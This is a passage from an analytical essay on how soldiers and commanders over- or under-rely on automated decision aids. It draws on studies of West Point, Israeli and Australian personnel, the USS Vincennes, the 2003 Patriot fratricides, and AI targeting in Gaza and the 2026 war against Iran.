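General trust in AI doesn't explain the difference either, since on a scale from 0 to 1 the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. The two groups differed much more in their specific beliefs about AI. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while members of the public who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 points. An assessor who relied on the overall trust score would have expected the two groups to behave alike.

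The nine-country study suggests that more experience of AI does not steadily reduce over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Over-reliance was greater among people with a little background and levelled off among those with the most. Kahn and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. Two units with the same average experience could therefore behave differently if one had only moderately experienced people and the other a mix of novices and experts.

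The West Point experiment could not test whether people fail to act when an aid gives no alert, because participants could not revise their answers in rounds without a recommendation.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments on how 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve a strike. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran the experiments with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI targeting aid that a real military uses.

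Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports experiments that found no evidence of automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky notes that this is one study with "clear limitations".

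The researchers call the preference for human officers algorithm aversion. It was also disuse if the personnel rejected an aid that would have helped them. That depends on how often the aid and the officers were each right, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives those figures.

Soldiers can approve human officers' targets more often than an AI's because they trust the AI too little or the officers too much. Suppose the AI's recommendations are right 88% of the time, as the imaginary aid's labels are when there is no snow, and a strike requires 90% certainty. Refusing the AI's targets is then correct, however accurate the officers are. Approving the officers' targets is also correct if they are right 92% of the time, but it is a mistake if they are right only 80% of the time. Refusing the AI's targets would be disuse only if the threshold were below 88%.

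The effect of civilian harm doesn't prove that people trusted the AI less in those cases, because expected harm to bystanders raises the certainty a strike requires. In the earlier rule, *G* was the gain from striking a real target, *L* the loss from striking a wrong one and *M* the loss from leaving a real one alone. If *C* is the harm to bystanders that the strike will cause either way, striking is better when the probability that the target is real is greater than

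(*L* + *C*) / (*L* + *G* + *M*).

Let *G* be 10, *L* 30 and *M* zero. With no bystanders nearby, the threshold is 30/40, or 75%. If there are bystanders and the expected harm to them counts as 6, the threshold rises to 36/40, or 90%. Suppose an officer thinks that human analysts are right 92% of the time and the AI 88%. He will approve targets from both sources when there are no bystanders, but only the analysts' targets when there are. His trust in the AI is the same in both cases, and only slightly lower than his trust in the analysts. An experimenter who looked only at his approvals would see a strong aversion to the AI that appeared only when civilians were at risk.

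The lack of accuracy data also limits the finding about automation bias. As Shereshevsky describes them, the experiments compared responses to AI with responses to human officers. Personnel who don't favour the AI are not giving it special deference, but they could still approve too many bad targets from both sources. To find out whether personnel catch the AI's mistakes, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew to be wrong and count how often people approved them.

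More detailed information closed the gap, perhaps because people then judged the evidence instead of its source. The extra detail would be an improvement if it helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones, but it could have replaced disuse with misuse if it only made them approve more of the AI's targets.

Approvals also depend on more than trust. According to a reader's summary of the paper in a comment under Schneier's post, men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. An assessor who used approval rates to compare two units' trust in an aid might instead be measuring how the units felt about the enemy.

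### Australian cadets and labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Each played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance party, and watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, a stranger approached or walked past a member of the party. The participant could aim with a mouse and click to shoot, or let the clip run to its end.

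The researchers varied the stranger's clothing or sex, and whether the stranger carried a gun or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels imitating the output of Athena AI, a program that detects and classifies objects. These labels were sometimes wrong. The rules of engagement allowed participants to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

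The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they saw for themselves. They point out that both supporters and critics of military AI usually assume that soldiers will pay attention to its output.

Ignoring the labels was not necessarily disuse. A cadet who could plainly see a rifle learned nothing from a label reading "rifle", and one who could plainly see a phone was right to ignore a wrong label. Ignoring the labels would count as disuse only if it led to mistakes that correct labels could have prevented. Cadets had also been warned in the briefing that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even a correct label for a gun could not establish that its owner intended to attack.

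The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The 81 participants made 972 decisions. If the clips were split equally among correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, each group contained 324 decisions. With about 80% of decisions correct in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 6 percentage points. The researchers could easily have missed an extra 5 bad decisions in 100 caused by wrong labels, though 5 more bad shots in 100 would matter a great deal to an army.

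### What senior officers say would earn their trust

These experiments recorded decisions, whereas Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what makes officers trust an AI. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment in which officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges judged hypothetical AI systems for use in decisions at the highest level of war. The systems' features varied at random, which let him estimate how much each feature affected the officers' judgments.

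The officers trusted the AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise and left people some control, and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because officers can describe careful standards in a survey and still accept a machine's output unchecked when they are tired or short of time. The experiment did not give the officers an aid with a record of right and wrong answers, so they had nothing to misuse or disuse. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which combines the attitude and the behaviour that Lee and See keep separate.

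The results are more useful for showing which kinds of information affect trust. Precision concerns the aid's performance, while a non-lethal role concerns its purpose. International oversight might encourage better testing, but an officer can't use it to judge whether a particular recommendation is right. If officers trust an AI more under oversight even when it is no more accurate, their trust no longer matches its capability. An assessor could check for this by asking officers how many recommendations out of 100 they expect to be right with and without the oversight.

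### The dispute over the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, a network of radars and computers. Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

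The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports part of that account. The Secretary of Defense approved its findings on 19 August 1988 (Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988). The inquiry found little fault with Aegis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Before the report came out, Pentagon sources told Time (*Blaming Men Not Machines*) that sailors under the pressure of combat misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain.

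Misreading data is different from rejecting a correct identification. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that, soon after take-off, Aegis detected Flight 655's transponder answering radar signals with a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use. An operator also had a Mode II signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport and wrongly attributed it to the aircraft taking off.

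The officer coordinating the ship's air defence accepted the operator's conclusion because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both codes, which made the Mode III code weak evidence that the aircraft was civilian. He asked a sailor to check the published flight schedule, and the sailor told him no flight was due. The room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the flight was late. The captain then received a report that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

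On this account, Aegis supplied a code consistent with either an airliner or a fighter, without identifying the aircraft as an airliner, and the crew combined that code with a signal from another plane. The officer who accepted the Mode II report was not overruling the machine. He also tried to check the schedule, which shows that he was looking for evidence of a civilian flight.

The crew's mistake about the aircraft's altitude is better evidence of disuse. The ship's data tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and sending only Mode III, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Aegis therefore had the right information, yet the crew concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed this among the crew's mistakes when he presented the findings, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon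 Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported. It was disuse if somebody saw the correct altitude and dismissed it, or never looked, but if he misread the number, he was trying to rely on the system.

Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives a third explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, which the crew used to refer to it, and given the old number to an American jet descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. This is a secondary account on a local airport's website, so it needs support from the inquiry's own evidence. If it is right, the captain relied on accurate information and was misled because he didn't know the number had changed.

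Each explanation would call for a different response. A crew that distrusted Aegis would have needed evidence of its accuracy. That evidence would not have helped a crew that misread the display or asked about the wrong track, because such a crew already believed it was using what Aegis provided. The crew clearly failed to benefit from an accurate aid, but the evidence that distrust was the cause is weak.

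### From survey scenarios to combat

When a survey experiment randomly varies whether a recommendation comes from an AI or a person, any difference in responses must come from the source or from chance. The Israeli experiments are therefore good evidence that some soldiers respond differently to an AI under the conditions tested. But the rates at which people follow or reject advice in a survey can't be carried over to combat, because they depend on features of the survey that combat doesn't share.

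One such feature is the share of wrong advice. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People in the West Point experiment saw only ten aircraft, and about half the advice they received was wrong, so they could not get used to an aid that was nearly always right. The experiment may therefore underestimate how often they would follow such an aid's rare mistakes.

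The participants also had to give an answer before they saw the advice. On a vehicle-recognition screen, the label is usually there when the soldier first looks, as it was in the Australian clips. Having both groups answer first makes it easier to compare cadets with the public, but it may have made both groups look more independent of the advice than they would be with a real aid.

The effect of danger on these results is harder to predict. Dzindolet and colleagues expected soldiers in combat to reject automation too often, while research on workload suggests that busy people check it less. None of these surveys exposed people to physical danger, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Soldiers also work in teams and under orders, so operators in Gaza who reportedly approved AI recommendations in as little as 20 seconds may have been following procedure as much as trusting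 the AI. Surveys that test people one at a time also can't reproduce what happened on the Vincennes, where a mistake passed from one person to another before it reached the captain.

An army could make such experiments more realistic by using its own aid's outputs at their true error rate, including vehicles that the aid missed, and by recording soldiers' unaided answers on a separate set of similar pictures. The main difficulty is again that wrong labels are scarce. If 200 soldiers each judged ten clear pictures with the imaginary aid, they would see about 100 wrong labels in total, or one for every two soldiers. The army could then estimate how often the group follows wrong labels, but it would learn almost nothing about any one soldier or crew.

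## Tracing faulty reliance to designers and commanders

When a crew has wrongly relied on an aid, an assessor still has to find out whether the crew had any real choice. The cause may be the aid's design, the crew's orders or a shortage of trained people. Parasuraman and Riley's category of abuse covers such cases. The best-documented military example is Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

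### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery on its radar display. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

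The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the British board of inquiry into the loss. Patriot recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, to match the known threat from Iraq.

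The system also checked for a reply from IFF ("identification friend or foe"), equipment that answers a radio query with a code. The Tornado didn't reply. Its IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but it had no codes loaded for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had little idea what else was in the air.

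The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training covered mostly generic threats and little about spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. The crew followed its rules of engagement, which the board also thought too weak to protect friendly aircraft. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

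The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence of an enemy missile than it seemed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. If one friendly flight in 20 failed to reply, there would have been 200 such flights for every enemy missile. Without a reply, the crew had only the flight profile to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile.

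The same imbalance explains how a system that rarely misclassifies aircraft can still be dangerous to them. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If two million observations led to two shootings, the error rate was one in a million. Yet two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

Those 11 engagements also show why trust should be specific to each label. Patriot classified ten of the targets as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. It classified the other, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile. One case can't show how reliable that label was, but crews had no good reason to infer its reliability from Patriot's record against ballistic missiles.

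### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired. Batteries put their launchers on standby, so the automatic engagement mode stayed on but the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18.

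An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after the launch. It thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this judgment a clear case of hindsight bias. He believes the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what making the launchers ready would do.

When the director gave the order, he misjudged what the machine would do next. He hadn't decided to trust the false track and was still preparing to deal with it, so the order itself wasn't over-reliance in the usual sense. A better estimate of how often Patriot classified missiles correctly would not have prevented his mistake.

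### Decisions made before the war

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to explain why its crews had made such mistakes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces them to "undisciplined automation", which he defines in the words Parasuraman and Riley use to define abuse. Patriot's designers left crews to handle whatever the system couldn't. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

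Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers didn't fully correct the problem, and crews' training and procedures didn't cover it. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them mainly in fixed drills. Its own inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a deadly weapon.

Some of the trouble began with Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made that mode necessary, because people couldn't control such fast engagements step by step. The Army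 trusted Patriot more after its apparent success, and then cut crews' training and experience.

Hawley had warned about this course in an unpublished 1992 paper. The warning makes his account more credible, but it also gives him a reason to favor this explanation. The British board reached similar conclusions about the criteria and training, although it shared information with the American investigators. The Pentagon's test office reported in 2004, in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, that operational testing and the war had both revealed problems with the system.

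The Defense Science Board cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. It named poor IFF, poor communications and the way Patriot operated as the three main shortfalls. The first two would have endangered friendly aircraft even if people had fired every missile by hand.

### Sorting the causes

| Cause | Who could have prevented it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad missile criteria | Designers and those who prepared Patriot for Iraq | Abuse, disputable |
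| Known errors left out of training | Developers and Army trainers | Abuse |
| Teaching crews to fire early and trust the system | Trainers and commanders | Abuse, disputable |
| Missing radios and IFF codes | Planners | Neither |
| The Tornado's hidden IFF fault | Designers and maintainers of the aircraft | Neither |
| Firing on the Tornado | The battery's crew | Misuse, disputable |
| Making launchers ready in automatic mode | The tactical director, designers and trainers | Disputable |
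| Not stopping the interceptor after launch | The tactical director | Misuse, disputable |

Hawley says the Patriot crews misused the automation, by which he means they relied on it uncritically, but he doesn't put much blame on them. If misuse instead means a bad decision given what the crew could expect, the crew that shot down the Tornado may not have misused Patriot. Suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft and being hit by a real missile were equally bad. Then firing was the right decision if Patriot's identification of the target as a missile was more likely to be correct than not, and the Army had given the crew every reason to think it was.

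The crew could still have been wrong to fire so soon. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, the crew might have died. A fair judgment depends on how much of the minute was left when they fired and whether they knew that the classification might change.

The broad criteria are also debatable. Narrower ones would have protected more aircraft but might have missed an unfamiliar missile. Designers of any alarm face this trade-off. Their choice becomes abuse if they ignore how many friendly aircraft will trigger the alarm, or leave the crew to sort out the false alarms without the means to do so.

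Firing quickly would have been sensible under heavy missile attack, which the Defense Science Board accepted would require a largely automatic system and operators who trusted it. In Iraq, however, Patriot faced few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Keeping the same training was abuse if commanders knew how different the conditions would be, but some of them may have known no more than the crews. The clearest case of abuse is the failure to pass on information about known errors, because somebody had the test results before the war.

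Commanders can also impose disuse. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, but if one had, a crew that held its fire would have been obeying an order, whether or not it trusted the system.

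### How the Army and Navy used similar systems

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two. Both systems track aircraft and missiles, identify them and pick out threats. In their most automatic modes, they fire unless a person stops them.

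Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy has several qualified sailors identify each Aegis radar track, which they can do manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and told sailors that their training would never end. CSET concludes that the Army's doctrine and training biased its crews towards the machine's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human decisions.

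A system's operating mode alone doesn't determine how much people rely on it. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring human approval adds little protection if the crew has learned to approve whatever the system recommends.

The Navy's manual is weaker evidence of caution than CSET suggests. It also told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute and got no reply, so a Navy crew following the manual might have fired on the Tornado too.

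The machines also differ in ways that could affect reliance. Aegis crews can separately switch on automatic rules for querying aircraft, identifying them and removing false tracks, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from doctrine, and it includes no figures on how often crews in either service accepted wrong identifications. The Navy's preference for human judgement also didn't prevent the Vincennes disaster.

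### Approval times in Gaza

Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets, and an assessor can ask the same questions about these aids. The most disputed case is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. Lamensch's *AI at War* summarises an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers often approved targets in under 20 seconds, and that the error rate was 10%. If one marked person in ten was not a militant, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

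The Israeli military denied in April 2024 that it used AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. The footnote is based on one 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, so the dispute over approval times remains open.

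Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it can be interpreted in more than one way. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds after analysts have spent an hour checking it is in a different position from one who provides the only check. An assessor would need to know what earlier reviewers had verified, what the officer could see, and how often officers refused. If officers had time to examine the target but chose not to, they may have misused the aid, but if their superiors set a pace that made this impossible, the superiors abused it.

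Kahn and colleagues' version also directs attention to commanders. A commander who knows that the aid wrongly marks one in ten of the people it marks, and approves targets anyway, trusts it as much as its record justifies. He has chosen a threshold for using force, and people can object to that threshold as unlawful or immoral without claiming that anyone over-trusted a machine. If he assumed that a high confidence score meant high accuracy without having that tested, the complaint that he over-trusted the aid would be much stronger.

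### Staffing, tempo and the war against Iran

An assessor can often find out whether review was possible by dividing the working time by the number of outputs. Suppose the imaginary aid's 10,000 vehicles pass along the road in an eight-hour shift. In clear weather, the aid flags 680 as military, so one analyst has about 42 seconds for each flag. If a proper check takes two minutes, the post needs three analysts. In snow, the aid raises 4,040 flags, so one analyst has about seven seconds for each, and the post needs 17 analysts to check them properly. A commander who assigns one analyst has already decided that most flags won't get a proper check, even if the written procedure requires one.

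The same question arises with American systems. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If the new cell handles as many targets as the old one, each member is responsible for about 100 times as many as before. That may be harmless if the software replaced people who copied and filed information, but dangerous if it replaced people who checked the intelligence.

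In the war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, the command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. Even if accurate, that rate doesn't show how long people spent verifying targets, whether they skipped any checks, or how many targets they attacked. But Dorsey and Moffett worry that this tempo leaves no room for meaningful checks, which is a reason to ask how many people reviewed the targets and how many targets they refused.

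It also does not explain any particular strike. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and, according to Lamensch, killed 175 people. She blames faulty or outdated data and a rapid, automated targeting process, but gives no source. Dorsey and Moffett say only that outdated data may have been part of the cause. Neither account establishes that an AI aid selected the school. If an old record did cause the strike, the organisation would be at fault for not updating it, but this would be abuse of automation only if automating the work had removed a check that would have caught the mistake.

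### Whether abuse explains anything

Writers on military AI disagree about where its risks come from. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, argues that the main dangers of AI weapons are design problems and "not operator problems", because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the real risks come from how people use the machines.

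The difference between them is smaller than it sounds. Kahn, who also co-wrote the CSET comparison, thinks armed forces can use testing, doctrine and training to shape how people use systems. ARI's claim is too strong if it means operators never make avoidable mistakes. But Patriot's history shows that people far from the control station can make some of those mistakes much more likely.

Kahn and colleagues regard excessive reliance on an aid as human error unless procedures tell operators to follow it without thinking. The Army's instruction to trust Patriot without question nearly fits that exception, but the exception is too narrow. A commander who allows seven seconds for a check that takes two minutes also causes operators to accept the aid's output uncritically, even without ordering them to.

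Orders to rely on a machine aren't always abuse, however. Kahn notes that Navy pilots taking off from carriers must keep their hands off the control stick while the F/A-18's computer sets the plane's angle, because correcting the angle by hand makes a crash more likely. The rule is based on comparing the pilot with the computer at one narrow task. The Army's trust in Patriot had no such basis, since its own tests had shown that the system made mistakes.

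A sceptic could reply that the concept of abuse only moves the blame from the crew to the designers. Patriot's designers had deadlines and budgets, and Hawley describes a procurement process that rarely left time or money to redesign anything after a late test. If the crew's situation excuses the crew, the designers' situation might excuse them too, and nobody would be responsible.

This criticism is fair when people use "abuse" as a general complaint about the system. It is weaker when an investigator can name a decision, show that the person who made it had the relevant information and authority, and say what would probably have happened otherwise. The test reports on misclassification nearly meet this standard, but the public record doesn't show who read them. The investigator should judge designers as strictly as crews, by what they could have known at the time, not by how things turned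 out.

The category also leads to different remedies. Disciplining a crew makes sense only if another crew in its place would probably have acted differently. After 2003, the U.S. Army changed Patriot's software and procedures. It also said in its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) that it was adding satellite radio to give battalions a better picture of the air. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley described another change, a control called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This makes an accidental launch like the one at the F/A-18 less likely, whoever is on duty.

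### Signs that the fault lies above the crew

Similar errors across many crews suggest a common cause. Suppose 20 crews use the imaginary aid in snow and each sees 50 of its wrong labels. If every crew were 80% likely to follow each wrong label, a crew would usually follow between 34 and 46 of them, and differences within that range could be due to chance. The assessor would have no reason to single out a crew in that range. If instead 18 crews followed about ten wrong labels each and two followed 45 each, the assessor should look first at those two crews.

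Similar errors don't prove abuse, because the wrong labels may be on pictures that would fool anyone. An army could test this by randomly splitting twenty crews into two equal groups and giving one group two minutes for each label and the other ten seconds. If the hurried crews followed 80% of wrong labels and the others 50%, the time limit would account for 30 percentage points. The 50% that crews followed even with two minutes would need another explanation, such as poor training or difficult pictures.

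A fault that persists after the people involved have been replaced also suggests a cause beyond the individual operators. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. The crews had changed, but he thought their training was still too short and that the Army moved people on before they became proficient.

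Known human weaknesses don't excuse designers either. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Few people stay alert through that, so designing such a job and counting on constant vigilance is abuse of automation.

Faulty reliance is more likely to be individual misuse when the crew knew about the aid's weakness, had time and a better source of information, and was free to reject the aid, especially if other crews rejected it in the same conditions. That comparison is incomplete for Patriot because Hawley's accounts and the official summaries don't give the number of other crews that saw false missile tracks and held their fire. If many did, the crews that fired would seem more responsible for their error.

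### Assigning responsibility for a learned aid

Patriot classified objects by written criteria, so investigators could see which criteria the Tornado had met, ask who had chosen them, and recommend tighter ones. If an aid built with machine learning mislabels an ambulance, investigators may be unable to tell which feature caused the error, let alone who should have foreseen it.

Investigators can still examine the decisions people made about the aid, including which training pictures to use, which conditions to test, what score makes a label appear and what to tell the crew to expect. ARI proposes certifying systems before contracts are awarded, so that officials can review design choices and learn where a system is likely to fail. The certification record would also help investigators establish what the makers knew.

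Suppose the crew follows a wrong label on a vehicle in the new camouflage. If the makers knew that the aid was right only 40% of the time against that pattern and left this out of the briefing, the crew's mistake began with abuse. If they never tested the aid against the pattern, the judgment depends on whether they had reason to expect new camouflage in the field. If the errors came from a detail that nobody could reasonably have suspected, the first error might be nobody's fault. But if crews reported the errors and nobody collected the reports, the people running the programme would be responsible for the later ones.

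## Correcting trust with information, displays and training

When a crew is free to reject an aid but still relies on it wrongly, an army can try to correct the crew's trust. Telling the crew how reliable the aid is takes the least work. Showing a confidence score or an explanation with each label takes more, and training crews on an aid that fails takes the most.

These remedies have different effects. Telling an analyst that the imaginary aid is right 82.5% of the time calibrates his trust only on average. Telling him its accuracy with and without snow adds resolution and temporal specificity, which raises his score on the makers' 1,000 images from 825 to 865. To reach 905, he must also be able to recognise the new camouflage, which he cannot learn from reliability figures.

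### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Some of the most relevant experiments concern a combat-identification aid for foot soldiers, which Bryant (2009) describes in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report on a Canadian defence research project. A soldier points a laser on his rifle at a figure, and a transponder on the figure's helmet replies if the figure is a friend. If there is no reply, the figure is "unknown" and could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

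The chance that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on the mix of enemies and friends in the area. Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and one friend in five has a dead transponder. The aid will report 60 unknowns, of whom 50 (83%) are enemies. If he meets 10 enemies and 90 friends, it will report 28 unknowns, of whom 10 (36%) are enemies.

A soldier who knows these figures should change how readily he shoots. Let *p* be the chance that an unknown is an enemy, and assume for simplicity that shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. He should shoot if what he sees is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as typical of an enemy as of a friend. That threshold is 0.2 in the first case, so he should shoot unless what he sees is at least five times as typical of a friend as of an enemy. It is 1.8 in the second, so he should hold fire unless what he sees is almost twice as typical of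 an enemy as of a friend.

Signal detection theory calls this readiness to shoot *response bias* and separates it from *sensitivity*, the ability to tell friends from enemies. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used response bias to measure reliance in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. They had 24 people do a simulated version of the task with and without an aid, varied the aid's reliability, and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. Bryant adds that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves.

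The result supports telling soldiers the figure, but the experiment had only 12 people in each group. An experiment that small has a good chance of detecting only very large effects, of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so the true benefit may be smaller than the measured one.

A larger experiment was less encouraging. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a Canadian university community to look for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. It had two settings, and was right on 83 of 100 images with either. With one, it gave false alarms on 6 of the 50 images without a mine and missed 11 of the 50 mines. With the other, it gave 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines.

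The researchers told half the participants about the false alarms. These participants trusted the aid more on both settings but were no better at finding mines. With the aid, participants averaged 81% or 82% correct, compared with 84% in their second session without it. The informed group kept a steadier response bias when the setting changed, but the experiment doesn't show that this was closer to the best bias.

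The briefing was also misleading. The experimenters told participants to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials, but those were the false alarm rates among images without a mine. Across all trials, the rates were 12% and 6%. The experimenters gave no figure for missed mines, saying only that the aid might detect more or fewer of them. For the setting with more false alarms, it would have been clearer to say that about 79 in 100 flagged images contain a mine, as do about 12 in 100 unflagged images. These figures hold only if half of all images contain a mine, which is very unlikely at sea.

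Knowing an aid's limits may be more useful than knowing one overall figure. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a driving experiment in which some drivers learned beforehand what an automated car could and could not do. These drivers had more trust in both a capable car and a less capable one. They also had fewer accidents in the less capable car, presumably because they knew when to take over.

A briefing can go out of date during a mission, so the Canadian project also studied how to display reliability on the aid. The full study, *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011), compared a symbol that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell with one that showed reliability as a proportion. It also compared showing reliability together with the aid's identification and showing it in a separate place. According to Bryant, people distinguished friends from enemies better with the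 degrading symbol, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability and identification were shown together.

The layout may matter because a soldier under pressure might act on an identification before looking elsewhere for its reliability. But the reliability figure must also be correct. For the rifle aid, an army can estimate it from the number of working transponders and the likely mix of people in the area. For an aid that uses machine learning, the figure has to come from tests in conditions like the present ones.

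### Showing confidence case by case

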